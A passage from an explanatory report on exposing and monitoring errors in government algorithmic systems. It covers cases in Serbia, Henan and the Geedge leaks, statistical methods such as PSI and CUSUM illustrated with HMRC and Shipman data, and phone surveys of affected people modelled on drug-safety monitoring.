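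In Serbia, the World Bank financed the Social Card, a registry that combines data about welfare claimants from many state bodies. Social workers have consulted it since March 2022 when deciding on benefits. Local people again noticed the harm first. Jovana Andjela, an unemployed mother in Belgrade, took her case to the A11 Initiative, a local rights group, because she believed that errors in the registry had stopped her benefit, according to Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out*. The registry collects 130 pieces of data, and critics told Daily Sabah that claimants do not know how the state uses this data and can do little to correct mistakes.

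Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) brought such cases to an international audience. It concentrates on Roma and people with disabilities, and criticises a confusing appeals process and a lack of transparency. Amnesty International traced the registry's funding to a World Bank loan of €82.6 million for the public sector, of which the registry was only one part. It could not tell whether the Bank had checked the project for human rights risks, and it contacted the Bank five times without getting an answer before publication. A lender's documents are therefore most useful when they describe the algorithm in some detail, which is less likely when the algorithm is a small part of a large loan.

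The Serbian government has said that the registry makes the distribution of benefits fairer. The China-CEE Institute (2024) quotes a defence of the registry, according to which the number of recipients was already falling slightly before it began, and social workers can now see a claimant's property anywhere in the country. The earlier decline is a fair objection to blaming the registry for the whole fall, but neither point shows whether the data about a particular person were right, which is the question in individual cases. Serbian groups also challenged the law in court, with a supporting legal opinion from ESCR-Net, an international network of rights groups. In 2023 it was unclear when the court would hear the case.

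### Why officials in Henan were caught

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured health code on their phones to enter public places or travel. A red code was for people with the virus and their close contacts. In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped paying out savings, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June many depositors' codes turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus.

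Local staff first blamed database errors, and the city's hotline said it could not help because the codes did not come from the city, according to the Global Times. Depositors complained online and to reporters, and by 15 June *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) had brought the story to foreign readers. The city's discipline authority opened an investigation two days later, and Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported the punishments on 23 June. Two senior officials in the city's pandemic command had decided on the red codes and three others had carried out the order, according to SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. They targeted 1,317 depositors, only 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou.

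This was the only failure in this section that led to punishment. The punishment came within about ten days, in large part because the misuse was easy to see. Each victim could see the colour on a phone and knew of no infection or contact that could explain it. The victims also had money in the same few banks, and many were in touch because they were planning a protest. When hundreds of them compared their codes, a random fault was no longer a believable explanation.

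An ordinary software error would have been much harder to spot. Suppose a fault had wrongly turned 1,317 codes red at random among Henan's roughly 99 million people, or about one person in 75,000. Each of them might have assumed that an infected stranger had been on the same bus, and few would have met another victim. The public would also have had no culprit to be angry with. In Zhengzhou, blame stopped at city officials, and national leaders may have their own reasons to let the public expose people at that level.

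The abuse continued after the punishments. Depositors were still getting red codes on their phones the following month, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai. Thornton writes that police and men in white shirts also beat many of the protesters, and that dozens went to hospital. The only count of affected depositors comes from the authority that investigated its own city's officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether others received red codes for similar reasons.

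### What leaked files can prove

Some systems leave outsiders too little evidence to piece together how they are used. In 2024 more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for monitoring and censoring internet traffic. Reporters from several countries spent almost a year examining them with Amnesty International and specialist groups such as InterSecLab and the Tor Project, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). On 11 September 2025 more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences became public, including source code, work logs and internal messages, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. The Globe and Mail, one of the newspapers involved, reported that Geedge had supplied governments including those of Myanmar,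 Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

Leaked files can be forged, so reporters have to check them against facts that a forger could not control. The size and variety of the Geedge files made this easier. After their release, university researchers used the source code to build a working copy of the company's main firewall, and code that works would take an extraordinary amount of effort to fake. Others extracted almost seven million internet domains from the files and compared them with measurements of censorship in the countries concerned. These checks are strong evidence that the collection as a whole is real, but they do not authenticate every message, and a leaker may have left out files that would change the conclusions.

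Source code and customer lists show what a product can do and who bought it. They seldom show how often it blocks or flags the wrong person, because the records of individual decisions are on the customer's computers. A leak from a police database would be more useful for measuring those errors, but it would also expose the people the police had been watching.

The danger to the source is hard to remove. Work logs and messages can reveal which employees had access to a file, and the company can compare the leaked files with its access records. Reporters can protect the source by publishing their findings and keeping the documents private, but then nobody else can check the findings. Outside researchers could run Geedge's code only because the files themselves were made public. Some evidence carries less risk because no insider has to hand over internal records. Human Rights Watch, for instance,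 took apart a police app used in Xinjiang to learn how it worked.

### Which failures these routes miss

| Case | Evidence that outsiders obtained | What it established | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Court papers, families' own files, visits | Wrong matches had cost families their food cards | How many cancellations the system caused wrongly |
| Health contributions, Kenya | List of variables, survey data, a consultant's report | The type of formula overcharges most of the poorest households | How many actual members paid too much |
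| Takaful, Jordan | Loan documents, interviews | The design left out some families in need | The formula's error rate |
| Social Card, Serbia | Loan documents, claimants' cases | People lost benefits after the registry began | How many of the losses were errors |
| Health codes, Henan | Depositors' phones, an official investigation | Officials had ordered false red codes | Whether officials misused codes against others |
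| Geedge Networks | Leaked code, logs and messages | What the products do and which governments bought them | How often they flag or block people wrongly |

In the first five cases, people could see that something had happened to them because they lost food or money, received a bill or could not board a train. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, by Rebelo (2025), includes an even plainer example from the state of Haryana, where a family database marked living people as dead. Complaints from the people affected can miss errors in their favor, as happened in Kenya. The formula there made errors in both directions, but the public complaints were about bills that were too high. They were not about wealthy households paying too little, although that error also costs the health system money.

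Foreign involvement helped in five of the six cases, and in all but Henan it supplied much of the evidence or the labour. The World Bank published documents about Takaful, an international consultancy had assessed Kenya's formula, and Geedge's customers abroad gave foreign newspapers a reason to spend months on its files. A ministry that builds its own software with its own tax revenue gives outsiders none of these openings. Even foreign funding does not guarantee much attention. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) lists similar targeting programmes in Mauritania, Iraq, Tunisia and several other countries. The lack of a well-known scandal in one of these countries is not evidence that its formula works.

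Organisations that can do this work have to choose among countries because each case takes so long. The investigations in Telangana and Kenya and the review of the Geedge files each took roughly a year. India and Kenya have large English-speaking newsrooms, which makes cooperation easier and helps the results reach incident databases. The AI Incident Database has filed Human Rights Watch's report on Jordan, for example.

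Foreign help also rarely worked without local help. India's Supreme Court ordered the field checks, Kenya's Ombudsman forced SHA to respond, and Kenya's statistics bureau supplied the survey. In Telangana and Serbia, small local groups had found the victims before the international reports came out. Without these people and institutions, a foreign newsroom would have had few cases to investigate and little evidence to check them against.

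### Missing auditors and suppressed reporting

A government's systems may go unchecked because it has too few people who can check them, or because it punishes those who try. These problems need different remedies, and the response to a critical story is one indication of which problem a country has. Kenya's health authority stalled for months and then issued a press statement, while depositors in Henan who protested about their savings risked a beating.

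Where reporting is legal but skills and money are scarce, outside support can help a lot. Lighthouse Reports published the code for its Kenyan tests, and an audit office with one good statistician could rerun them with the real coefficients and SHA's own records. Grants to local newsrooms would also help, as would a rule that agencies publish their variables and test results before launch. In Telangana, a law barring agencies from citing a supplier's rights to justify secrecy would have removed one of the reporters' main obstacles.

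Where the state suppresses reporting, training auditors may improve their reports without getting them published. The evidence then has to come from a source the government does not control, such as a lender, a supplier's home country, or a test that people can run from abroad. Safe ways to pass on documents become more important than statistical training. Foreign organisations also have to consider the risk to the people they interview, since a family that complains about a faulty benefit system may depend on the same officials for food.

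Many places have both problems. Indian reporters could file requests, appeal and publish, and officials in Telangana mostly wore them down with delays. But the Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM wrote in their 2026 appeal that the state had used its combined databases to watch human rights activists, judges and politicians. If so, the people best placed to challenge a wrong match would have to challenge a system that the state was also using to watch them.

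## Watching a system's results for signs of error

Outcome monitoring means using statistics to check a system's results over time for signs of error. A deployer's records of all its decisions can show, before anybody complains, that a system has started to make more mistakes. The methods come from the armaments factories of the Second World War, and hospitals later adapted them.

A benefits office monitoring its fraud-scoring program would first choose a result that changes when the program goes wrong, such as the share of fraud flags that investigators confirm. It would then set the normal level of that result as a baseline. As cases came in, it would add up the evidence that the level had moved, and raise an alarm when the evidence passed a limit. Somebody would then have to investigate what had changed, because the alarm would not identify it.

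### Which results to watch

Some signals require ground truth about each case, and others need only the office's own logs.

| Signal | Needs ground truth? | Available after | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags confirmed on investigation | Yes, for flagged cases | Weeks or months | Easy cases close first |
| Appeals upheld | Yes, from the appeal body | Months or years | Most people may never appeal |
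| Gap between groups in wrong refusals | Yes | Months or years | Small groups have few cases |
| Gap between groups in all refusals | No | Days | The groups may differ in entitlement |
| Sudden jump in refusals | No | A day | The rules or the applicants may have changed |
| Calls and complaints | No | Days or weeks | People also call about confusing letters |
| Change in the input data | No | A day | Many changes are harmless |

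Signals that require knowing the correct answers measure error more directly, but they arrive late or not at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

The rate of upheld appeals is a less reliable sign of error where courts are weak. If judges seldom rule against a ministry, few appeals succeed however bad the system is, and people who expect to lose stop appealing. The rate is then lowest where errors are hardest to correct. A jump in refusals is a sign of error that does not depend on judges. If an office normally refuses 12% of applications and refuses 31% on the Monday after a software update, it has reason to investigate the update.

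### Changes in the input data

A system can become less accurate because the people or records it processes no longer resemble those its designers had in mind. Engineers call this drift, and they look for it by comparing recent inputs with older ones. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a characteristic such as age into ten bands and compares the share of people in each band then and now:

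PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if nothing has changed, and many companies treat a value above 0.2 as an alarm. But small batches differ from the past by chance. With ten bands and 50 people in the new batch, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how batch size affects false alarms. The experiment drew daily batches of records for 30 simulated days from an unchanged census dataset, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none. Staff at a small welfare office that used PSI daily would soon learn to ignore its alarms. The office could instead pool its cases into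 weekly or monthly batches, or use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. That test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and detected the larger of the shifts Singh introduced on up to 90% of days.

Drift, a change in a system's inputs, does not always make its decisions worse. If more young families apply for a benefit, the decisions may be as good as before. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a method for separating harmful shifts from harmless ones, and gives the example of a harmful shift in which hospitals use a medical tool on patients much older than those in its training data. A system can also get worse while its inputs stay the same, for instance when the law changes and it still applies the old rule.

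Monitoring also fails if the office watches the wrong property of the data. HMRC, the British tax authority, at first missed the unplanned extension of the child benefit travel search to five years. It told the National Audit Office that this was because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. Checking the oldest travel date in the file would have revealed the change on the first day.

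### The cumulative sum test

An office that compares each month's percentage with the last has to choose between reacting to chance and waiting a long time. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids much of this problem by carrying evidence over from one case to the next. For results that can only be yes or no, the rule is:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of case t)

Here S_t is the running score after case t, and it starts at zero. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a case's result if the system had got worse, divided by its probability if it had not. Taking logarithms lets the analyst combine these ratios by addition. The office raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h. The score cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of good results would push it so low that a later failure could go unnoticed.

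HMRC confirmed that 54% of the matches it investigated in the child benefit pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the later rollout. Suppose an analyst had wanted to detect a fall of that size.

- An eligible family has a probability of 62% if the rate has fallen and 46% if it has not. The ratio is 0.62/0.46, or 1.35, and its natural logarithm is 0.30, so each eligible case adds 0.30.
- An ineligible claimant has a probability of 38% if the rate has fallen and 54% if it has not. The ratio is 0.70 and its logarithm is −0.35, so each ineligible case subtracts 0.35.

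If the first four cases turn out to be eligible, eligible, ineligible and eligible, the score after each case is 0.30, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.54. While the true rate is 54%, the score falls by about 0.05 per case on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. Once the rate drops to 38%, the score rises by about 0.05 per case on average.

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes after about 83 cases on average. This is fewer than the 97 given by simple division (5/0.0515), because the score cannot go below zero and so early ineligible cases lower it less. An individual alarm could easily come after 40 cases or 150. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about once every 3,600 cases.

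| Threshold h | Average cases until the alarm after a fall to 38% | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 430 |
| 5 | 83 | 3,600 |
| 7 | 122 | 28,000 |

Raising the threshold is worthwhile here because the delay grows linearly while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Results on medical data are consistent with this. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for fairness between groups of patients, reports 48 runs in which the researchers deliberately introduced a shift. A loose threshold caught 41 of the shifts, missed seven, and gave false alarms in 11 runs. A threshold twice as high caught 38 and gave false alarms in 3.

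Outsiders can run a rough version of the test if an office publishes how many flags it resolved and how many it confirmed each month. If it resolved 200 and confirmed 80, the 120 unconfirmed flags would each add 0.30 to the score and the 80 confirmed flags would each subtract 0.35. The score would rise by about 8, which is enough on its own to trigger an alarm.

### Cases that resolve late

Eighty-three cases is a small number for HMRC, which suspended payments to 23,794 families in three months. But in October 2025 its resolved cases were not representative of the rest, because families who had emigrated often didn't reply and their cases stayed open. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had closed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, but only 10% of the ineligible ones.

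These delays can produce a false alarm. Suppose the true rate had stayed at 54%, so that 540 of every 1,000 matches were ineligible and 460 eligible. At the same closing speeds, HMRC would have closed 54 ineligible and 428 eligible cases by the end of December. Only 11% of the closed cases would have been ineligible, and the test would have raised an alarm after about two dozen cases even though the true rate had not changed.

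An analyst can correct for this by grouping cases by the week they opened and comparing each group with pilot cases of the same age. The analyst could also wait until nearly all the cases in a group have closed, but HMRC would then have waited until at least March, four months after it stopped opening new enquiries. It is faster to pick perhaps 100 new flags at random each week and settle them within days, by telephone or a home visit. A sample of that size would be roughly enough to raise an alarm a week after the rate fell. HMRC moved towards this approach when it restarted the checks in March 2026, with 50 new enquiries a week, a separate team checking every case, and follow-up calls to claimants.

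Telephone calls would have given an earlier warning in 2025. From early August to mid-September, HMRC handled about 7 calls a week for every 100 open enquiries. In the week beginning 29 September it handled 13. HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but the ratio already accounts for that. By the end of that week it had suspended payments to about 9,600 families. An alarm on the call ratio could have come before the remaining 14,200 or so suspensions, about 60% of the total. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and the baseline would have rested on a few quiet weeks. Calls also don't prove error, since many of these families had received a 14-page form, which could itself have prompted a call.

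### When the statistics would have caught Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a British family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients. His case is a rare chance to compare the date of a statistical alarm with the date on which people acted. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a test closely related to CUSUM to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. The test is "risk-adjusted" because it compares the deaths with the number expected for patients of that kind. With reasonable thresholds, it would have raised the alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

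People noticed the excess deaths much later than 1985. In March 1998 a doctor from a nearby practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying, but the police found no evidence against him. They arrested him that September, after the daughter of his last victim questioned a forged will. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes his 65th known victim, a woman he killed in January 1986, just after the earlier alarm date. He committed at least 150 of the confirmed murders after that date.

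The 13-year lead is theoretical, however, because nobody had compiled death rates for individual family doctors. When researchers later tried to compile them for the public inquiry into the murders, they found usable data only from 1993 onwards. The choice of baseline also matters, because a different comparison would have delayed detection by 12 years, to 1997, and saved very few lives.

The inquiry also needed to know how many innocent doctors such a test would flag. The researchers applied CUSUM to 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999, and 12 crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the same proportion held for the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, about 320 would have needed an investigation over seven years. Suspending doctors because of an alarm alone would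 be disastrous. Investigating that many is manageable if the investigations are discreet and begin by checking for harmless explanations, so Spiegelhalter and Best recommend the method as a screening tool.

In one respect, an AI system's errors are harder to monitor than deaths, which are certain and which the law requires somebody to register. No register lists the people a program has wrongly refused a benefit.

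### People who never appeal

A wrong decision that nobody challenges looks the same in the records as a correct one. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins, the office's records show 20 errors, or 2%, when the true figure is 20%. If the office makes appeals harder, its apparent error rate falls further. The child benefit figures have a similar flaw, because HMRC counted families who never replied as having left the country.

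A partial remedy is to review a random sample of unappealed decisions. In this example, 180 of the 970 people who did not appeal (18.6%) were entitled to the benefit. If reviewers checked a random 200 of these cases, they would expect to find about 37 errors and could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1.5%.

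In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI programs that grade medical notes written by other AI programs. In one of their constructed examples, the grader agrees with doctors on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. Doctors who read only the notes the grader flagged would never discover this, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random selection of the others.

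They also recommend hiding the program's decision from the reviewers, citing a study of breast X-rays in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer who can see that the system refused an application may be inclined to refuse it too, particularly if the reviewer works for the same ministry. The quality of random review therefore depends on how independent the reviewers are and what facts they can obtain. Interviewing applicants can supply facts missing from the file.

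### Systems that were wrong from the start

CUSUM detects change, so it cannot detect an error present from the first day. If a program wrongly refuses 20% of applicants from its launch and the office uses the first six months as its baseline, the baseline already includes those wrongful refusals. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes wrongly from the beginning, so a chart of its results could have stayed flat for years.

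The British baseline of 54% has this defect, since 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot were eligible. HMRC still judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives, partly because the other 61% was higher than the 50% rate at which its other Child Benefit checks confirmed fraud or error. A test that used the pilot as its baseline would have treated those wrongful suspensions as acceptable and raised an alarm only if results got worse.

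Errors are easier to detect with a baseline from outside the system, such as the error rate of the human process it replaced, results from districts that don't use it yet, or a random sample of cases that experts decide by hand before the launch. Each baseline has its own errors, and the old clerks may have been no better than the system. The 2003 study of Shipman also examined infant heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. The records went back to 1984, but the test could have raised an alarm only after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, because the register made it possible to compare Bristol with other hospitals.

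An office can also set an absolute limit. If HMRC had decided in advance that at most one suspended family in five could turn out to be eligible, the pilot would have failed and the rollout would have had to wait. Choosing the limit is a political decision about how much harm to innocent families is acceptable.

### Small groups

An overall error rate can hide a very high error rate in a small group. Families in Northern Ireland made up about 3.5% of the British suspensions, and 90% of those families were eligible. If the eligible share everywhere else had stayed at the pilot's 46%, the national figure would have risen only to 47.5%. A test designed to catch a change of 16 percentage points would probably miss such a small rise.

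A separate chart for Northern Ireland would have given an alarm after about 22 resolved cases, because the effect there was so large. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 54% to 38%, would take 83 resolved cases, or more than eight months for a group with only ten a month.

Offices also rarely know in advance which group to watch, and checking many groups produces more false alarms. If every person belongs to 12 of the groups, such as those based on region, sex, nationality and family size, false alarms will come about 12 times as often, or once every 300 cases. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7.5 brings the rate back down, but each real alarm then takes about 48 more cases to appear.

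*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests, corrected for multiple groups, to reports from affected people. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found the groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. The method depends on who reports. If members of one group are more afraid to complain than others, the number of complaints will understate the harm to them. An office can instead review extra cases from small groups if it records who belongs to them. But many agencies do not record ethnicity or disability, and in some countries a list of minority households would itself be dangerous.

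### How far practice has got

The most detailed official account of current practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and good ground truth to compare results with. They also did not know how to set baselines or the thresholds that should trigger a review. The report concentrates on generative AI, such as chatbots, and records what participants said rather than how often each problem occurs. Still, the participants had far more money and expertise than the average welfare office, and they struggled with the same early steps.

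The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how to analyse the data they collect.

There is also little evidence that monitoring works in ordinary use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated monitoring on a live system. Most of the other evaluations used stored data or controlled experiments, where the correct answers are usually available at once and nobody has to decide what to do about an alarm. The review also found that software now does much of the observing and detecting, while investigating and responding to problems still depend heavily on people.

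One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using CUSUM to track how often doctors disagree with an AI grader. They suggest that an alarm should lead to a review of the system, the grader, its criteria and the mix of patients, because a change in any of them could be the cause. They warn against simply switching a program off if it also blocks unsafe outputs. A benefits office could respond to an alarm by stopping new suspensions and continuing to pay the families already under investigation while it looks for the cause. A false alarm would cost the office some money, much of it recoverable, but a family that has missed its rent may lose its home before the office finds the cause.

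## Asking the people affected

Outcome monitoring depends on the deployer's records, and the deployer may keep poor ones or refuse to share them. The people whose cases the system handled have some of the same information. They know whether a payment arrived, when it stopped, and whether they had really moved abroad. Researchers or auditors can survey a random sample of them.

Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for asking people directly. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that India's authorities registered only 8,292 complaints about the public food ration system between 2012 and 2016. The system serves hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32% of its food never reaches them. Phoning people chosen at random also reaches those who do not know they can complain or are afraid to. Results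 can then be compared across districts even if people in one district complain far less, as long as frightened families answer honestly.

### How many people to call

If 5% of cut-offs are wrong, 59 completed calls to randomly chosen people who were cut off give a 95% chance of reaching at least one person the office wrongly cut off. The chance that all 59 calls reach people whose cut-offs were right is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

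Estimating how common the errors are takes many more calls. If 3 of the 59 people turn out to be entitled, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Among 20,000 cut-offs, between about 200 and 2,800 families could have been wrongly cut off.

| True share of wrong cut-offs | Calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Calls to estimate the share to within a fifth of its value |
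|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 384 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,825 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,508 |

These numbers barely depend on how many people the office cut off, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A survey of 1,825 people is about as precise for a country with two million people cut off as for one with 50,000. But separate estimates for each region or ethnic group require a full sample from each.

The table counts completed interviews with people who know whether they were entitled, but in real surveys some calls fail and some people are mistaken about their rights. If fewer than half of the calls succeed, as in the Indian experiment below, the caller must try about 124 numbers to complete 59 interviews. If 5% of cut-offs were wrong, and 5% of the people rightly cut off sincerely believe they were entitled, the survey will record almost 10% wrong cut-offs. Interviewers should therefore ask about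 facts, such as where the family lives and what it earns, and then check the documents of everyone who seems to have been wrongly cut off, which would be about six families in 59 interviews.

### Telangana's calls to farmers

Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues tested phone surveys in Telangana, the state that used Samagra Vedika to cancel food cards. They studied a different programme, in which no algorithm decided who got paid. From May 2018 the state paid landowning farmers 4,000 rupees (about $55) per acre before each growing season. Agricultural officers handed out the cheques at a meeting in each village. A farmer who missed it had to go to a government office and get two officials to sign.

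The researchers chose 122 of the 498 officers by lottery. Shortly before the first meetings, the state's agriculture commissioner told these officers by video link that a call centre would phone at least 100 farmers in each officer's area. The officers and their superiors would then see a rating based on the farmers' answers. The department did not tell the other 376 officers about the scheme. The call centre completed 22,127 interviews, which took four minutes on average.

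The researchers measured the effect with bank records covering all 5.7 million farmers, including those without phones. In the comparison areas, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected the calls, so 7.8% fewer farmers were left without their money. About 17,800 more farmers were paid. The calls led to about $1 million in extra payments and cost about $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered.

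The officers received their ratings only in July, after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash, so the improvement must have come from officers expecting the calls, not from anything the calls revealed. This suggests that a clerk who knows somebody will phone the families might read a file more carefully before approving an AI system's fraud flag. It does not show that phone calls would uncover a fault in the system itself.

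In the experiment, farmers' answers were fairly reliable, matching the bank records on whether a cheque had been cashed in 88.6% of cases. Comparing individual officers was harder because the sample in each area was small. For pairs of officers in the same district, the calls and the bank records gave opposite rankings in 31% of cases. Chance accounted for 22 of those 31 percentage points, and about 300 calls per subdistrict would have reduced the 22 to 10. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the calls good enough for deciding which officers to push harder, but perhaps not for suspending or promoting anyone.

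They also expect such monitoring to improve services only where politicians want them improved. Telangana's government had an election coming and wanted the money to arrive. A ministry that does not want to know how many families its software has wrongly cut off has no reason to pay for the calls.

### Jharkhand's missing rations

In Jharkhand, another Indian state, researchers used surveys to measure the harm from an automated check. The state began requiring families to confirm their identity by fingerprint when they collected subsidised food. The shop's machine compared the print with the record linked to the person's Aadhaar (national identity) number. Such a check can turn away an entitled person whose worn fingerprint does not match or whose number is missing from the ration records. It does not predict anything about the person, and the main risk comes from the rule that people cannot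 collect food without a match.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combines a randomised experiment with a study of later changes that the state did not randomise. The experiment's comparison between groups matters because families miss rations for many other reasons, such as a shop running out of rice. Corruption fell during the reforms, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

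The state also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, saying they belonged to "ghost beneficiaries", invented people whose food somebody else was collecting. The Wire reported that the researchers' sample survey found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Some of these households may have been ineligible for other reasons, but they existed, which contradicts the state's stated reason for most of the cancellations. This would have been hard to learn from government files, which listed the families as ghosts.

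Other researchers dispute what the reforms achieved. The state briefly reduced grain deliveries to shops that, according to the machines' records, should still have had stock, and corruption fell. Drèze and several co-authors argue in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that this episode does not change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". The two groups disagree mainly about the gain, since both found that the checks had hurt people entitled to the food.

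### What drug safety officials learned

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem with complaints. After a medicine goes on sale, they rely largely on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For specific serious reactions, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

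Regulators cannot correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor. If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the reported one. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which gives factors from about 6 to 50. Encouraging people to report more is not enough either. When Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced a malaria vaccine, they trained health workers and offered several ways to report, some of them by phone. *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Ashie, Mandale and colleagues, 2026) still lists under-reporting among the main problems.

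The alternative is cohort event monitoring. Health workers enrol patients when they receive a medicine and contact all of them at set times, whether or not anyone has complained. Because the staff know how many people they enrolled, they can calculate how often problems occur. The World Health Organization recommends the method, and *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) describes nine years of it at five rural health facilities in Senegal.

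Another study in Senegal, *Evaluation of Two Strategies for Community-Based Safety Monitoring during Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (Ndiaye, Diallo and colleagues, 2018), compared two ways of collecting reports of health problems in children who took a medicine to prevent malaria. It covered more than 134,000 monthly treatments.

| Method | Problems reported per 1,000 children treated per month |
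|---|---|
| National voluntary system | 2.4 |
| Home visits to every family after treatment | 21.6 |
| Trained village workers and nurses with a phone app | 30.6 |

The highest rate came from families who had to make contact themselves but could go to a trained health worker in their own village. The project team also contacted any health worker who had sent nothing the day before. A welfare ministry could copy this for less than a survey would cost, if families trusted the village worker.

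A method can collect more reports without finding more side effects, because children often get fevers during malaria season anyway. Experts judged 27% of the problems in the app group to be probably related to the medicine and another 36% possibly related. Vomiting, a known side effect, was about equally common with home visits and the app, which suggests that both methods were detecting real side effects. Neither found a serious reaction to the medicine.

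*Active vaccine safety surveillance* (Odhiambo, Akech and colleagues, 2025), a study of Covid-19 vaccines in Kenya, dealt with this problem by asking people how they had felt before vaccination. It followed 1,000 people daily for a week. Of those who completed the week, 62% reported at least one symptom, such as tiredness or headache. But a third of the 1,000 had already had symptoms in the three days before their vaccination, and headaches were not significantly more common afterwards. A survey of benefit cut-offs likewise needs a comparison, such as families the system did not flag, because some payments would go astray even without the software.

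Even a large cohort can miss rare harms. *Adverse events following immunization during COVID-19 mass vaccination campaigns* (Kayumba, Duga and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,766 vaccinated people in the Democratic Republic of Congo by phone for 28 days. Nearly 24% reported a health problem, with a 95% margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. But if none of them had a particular reaction, the study could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,588. The Kenyan team wanted 10,000 participants to detect rarer problems, but enrolled 2,440.

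*Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa* calls cohorts "very expensive and laborious", though that judgement dates from before most families had a phone. Text messages are cheaper than calls but get fewer answers. *Active surveillance of immunization adverse effects* describes an Ethiopian trial with 396 parents, in which 93% of those phoned reported on their child's health, compared with 71% of those texted.

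An audit office could use the same design for a benefits program. It would enrol 1,000 randomly chosen people on the day the program scored them and phone them after one, four and twelve weeks. The calls would also identify people whose payments stopped for a month and then resumed, whom a later survey might miss.

### When people are afraid to answer

A farmer may not want to tell a stranger on a government line that an official demanded a bribe. If a call centre interviews only three people in a village and one reports a bribe, the official may guess who it was. Publishing results only for larger areas reduces this risk, but it does not help someone who distrusts the caller.

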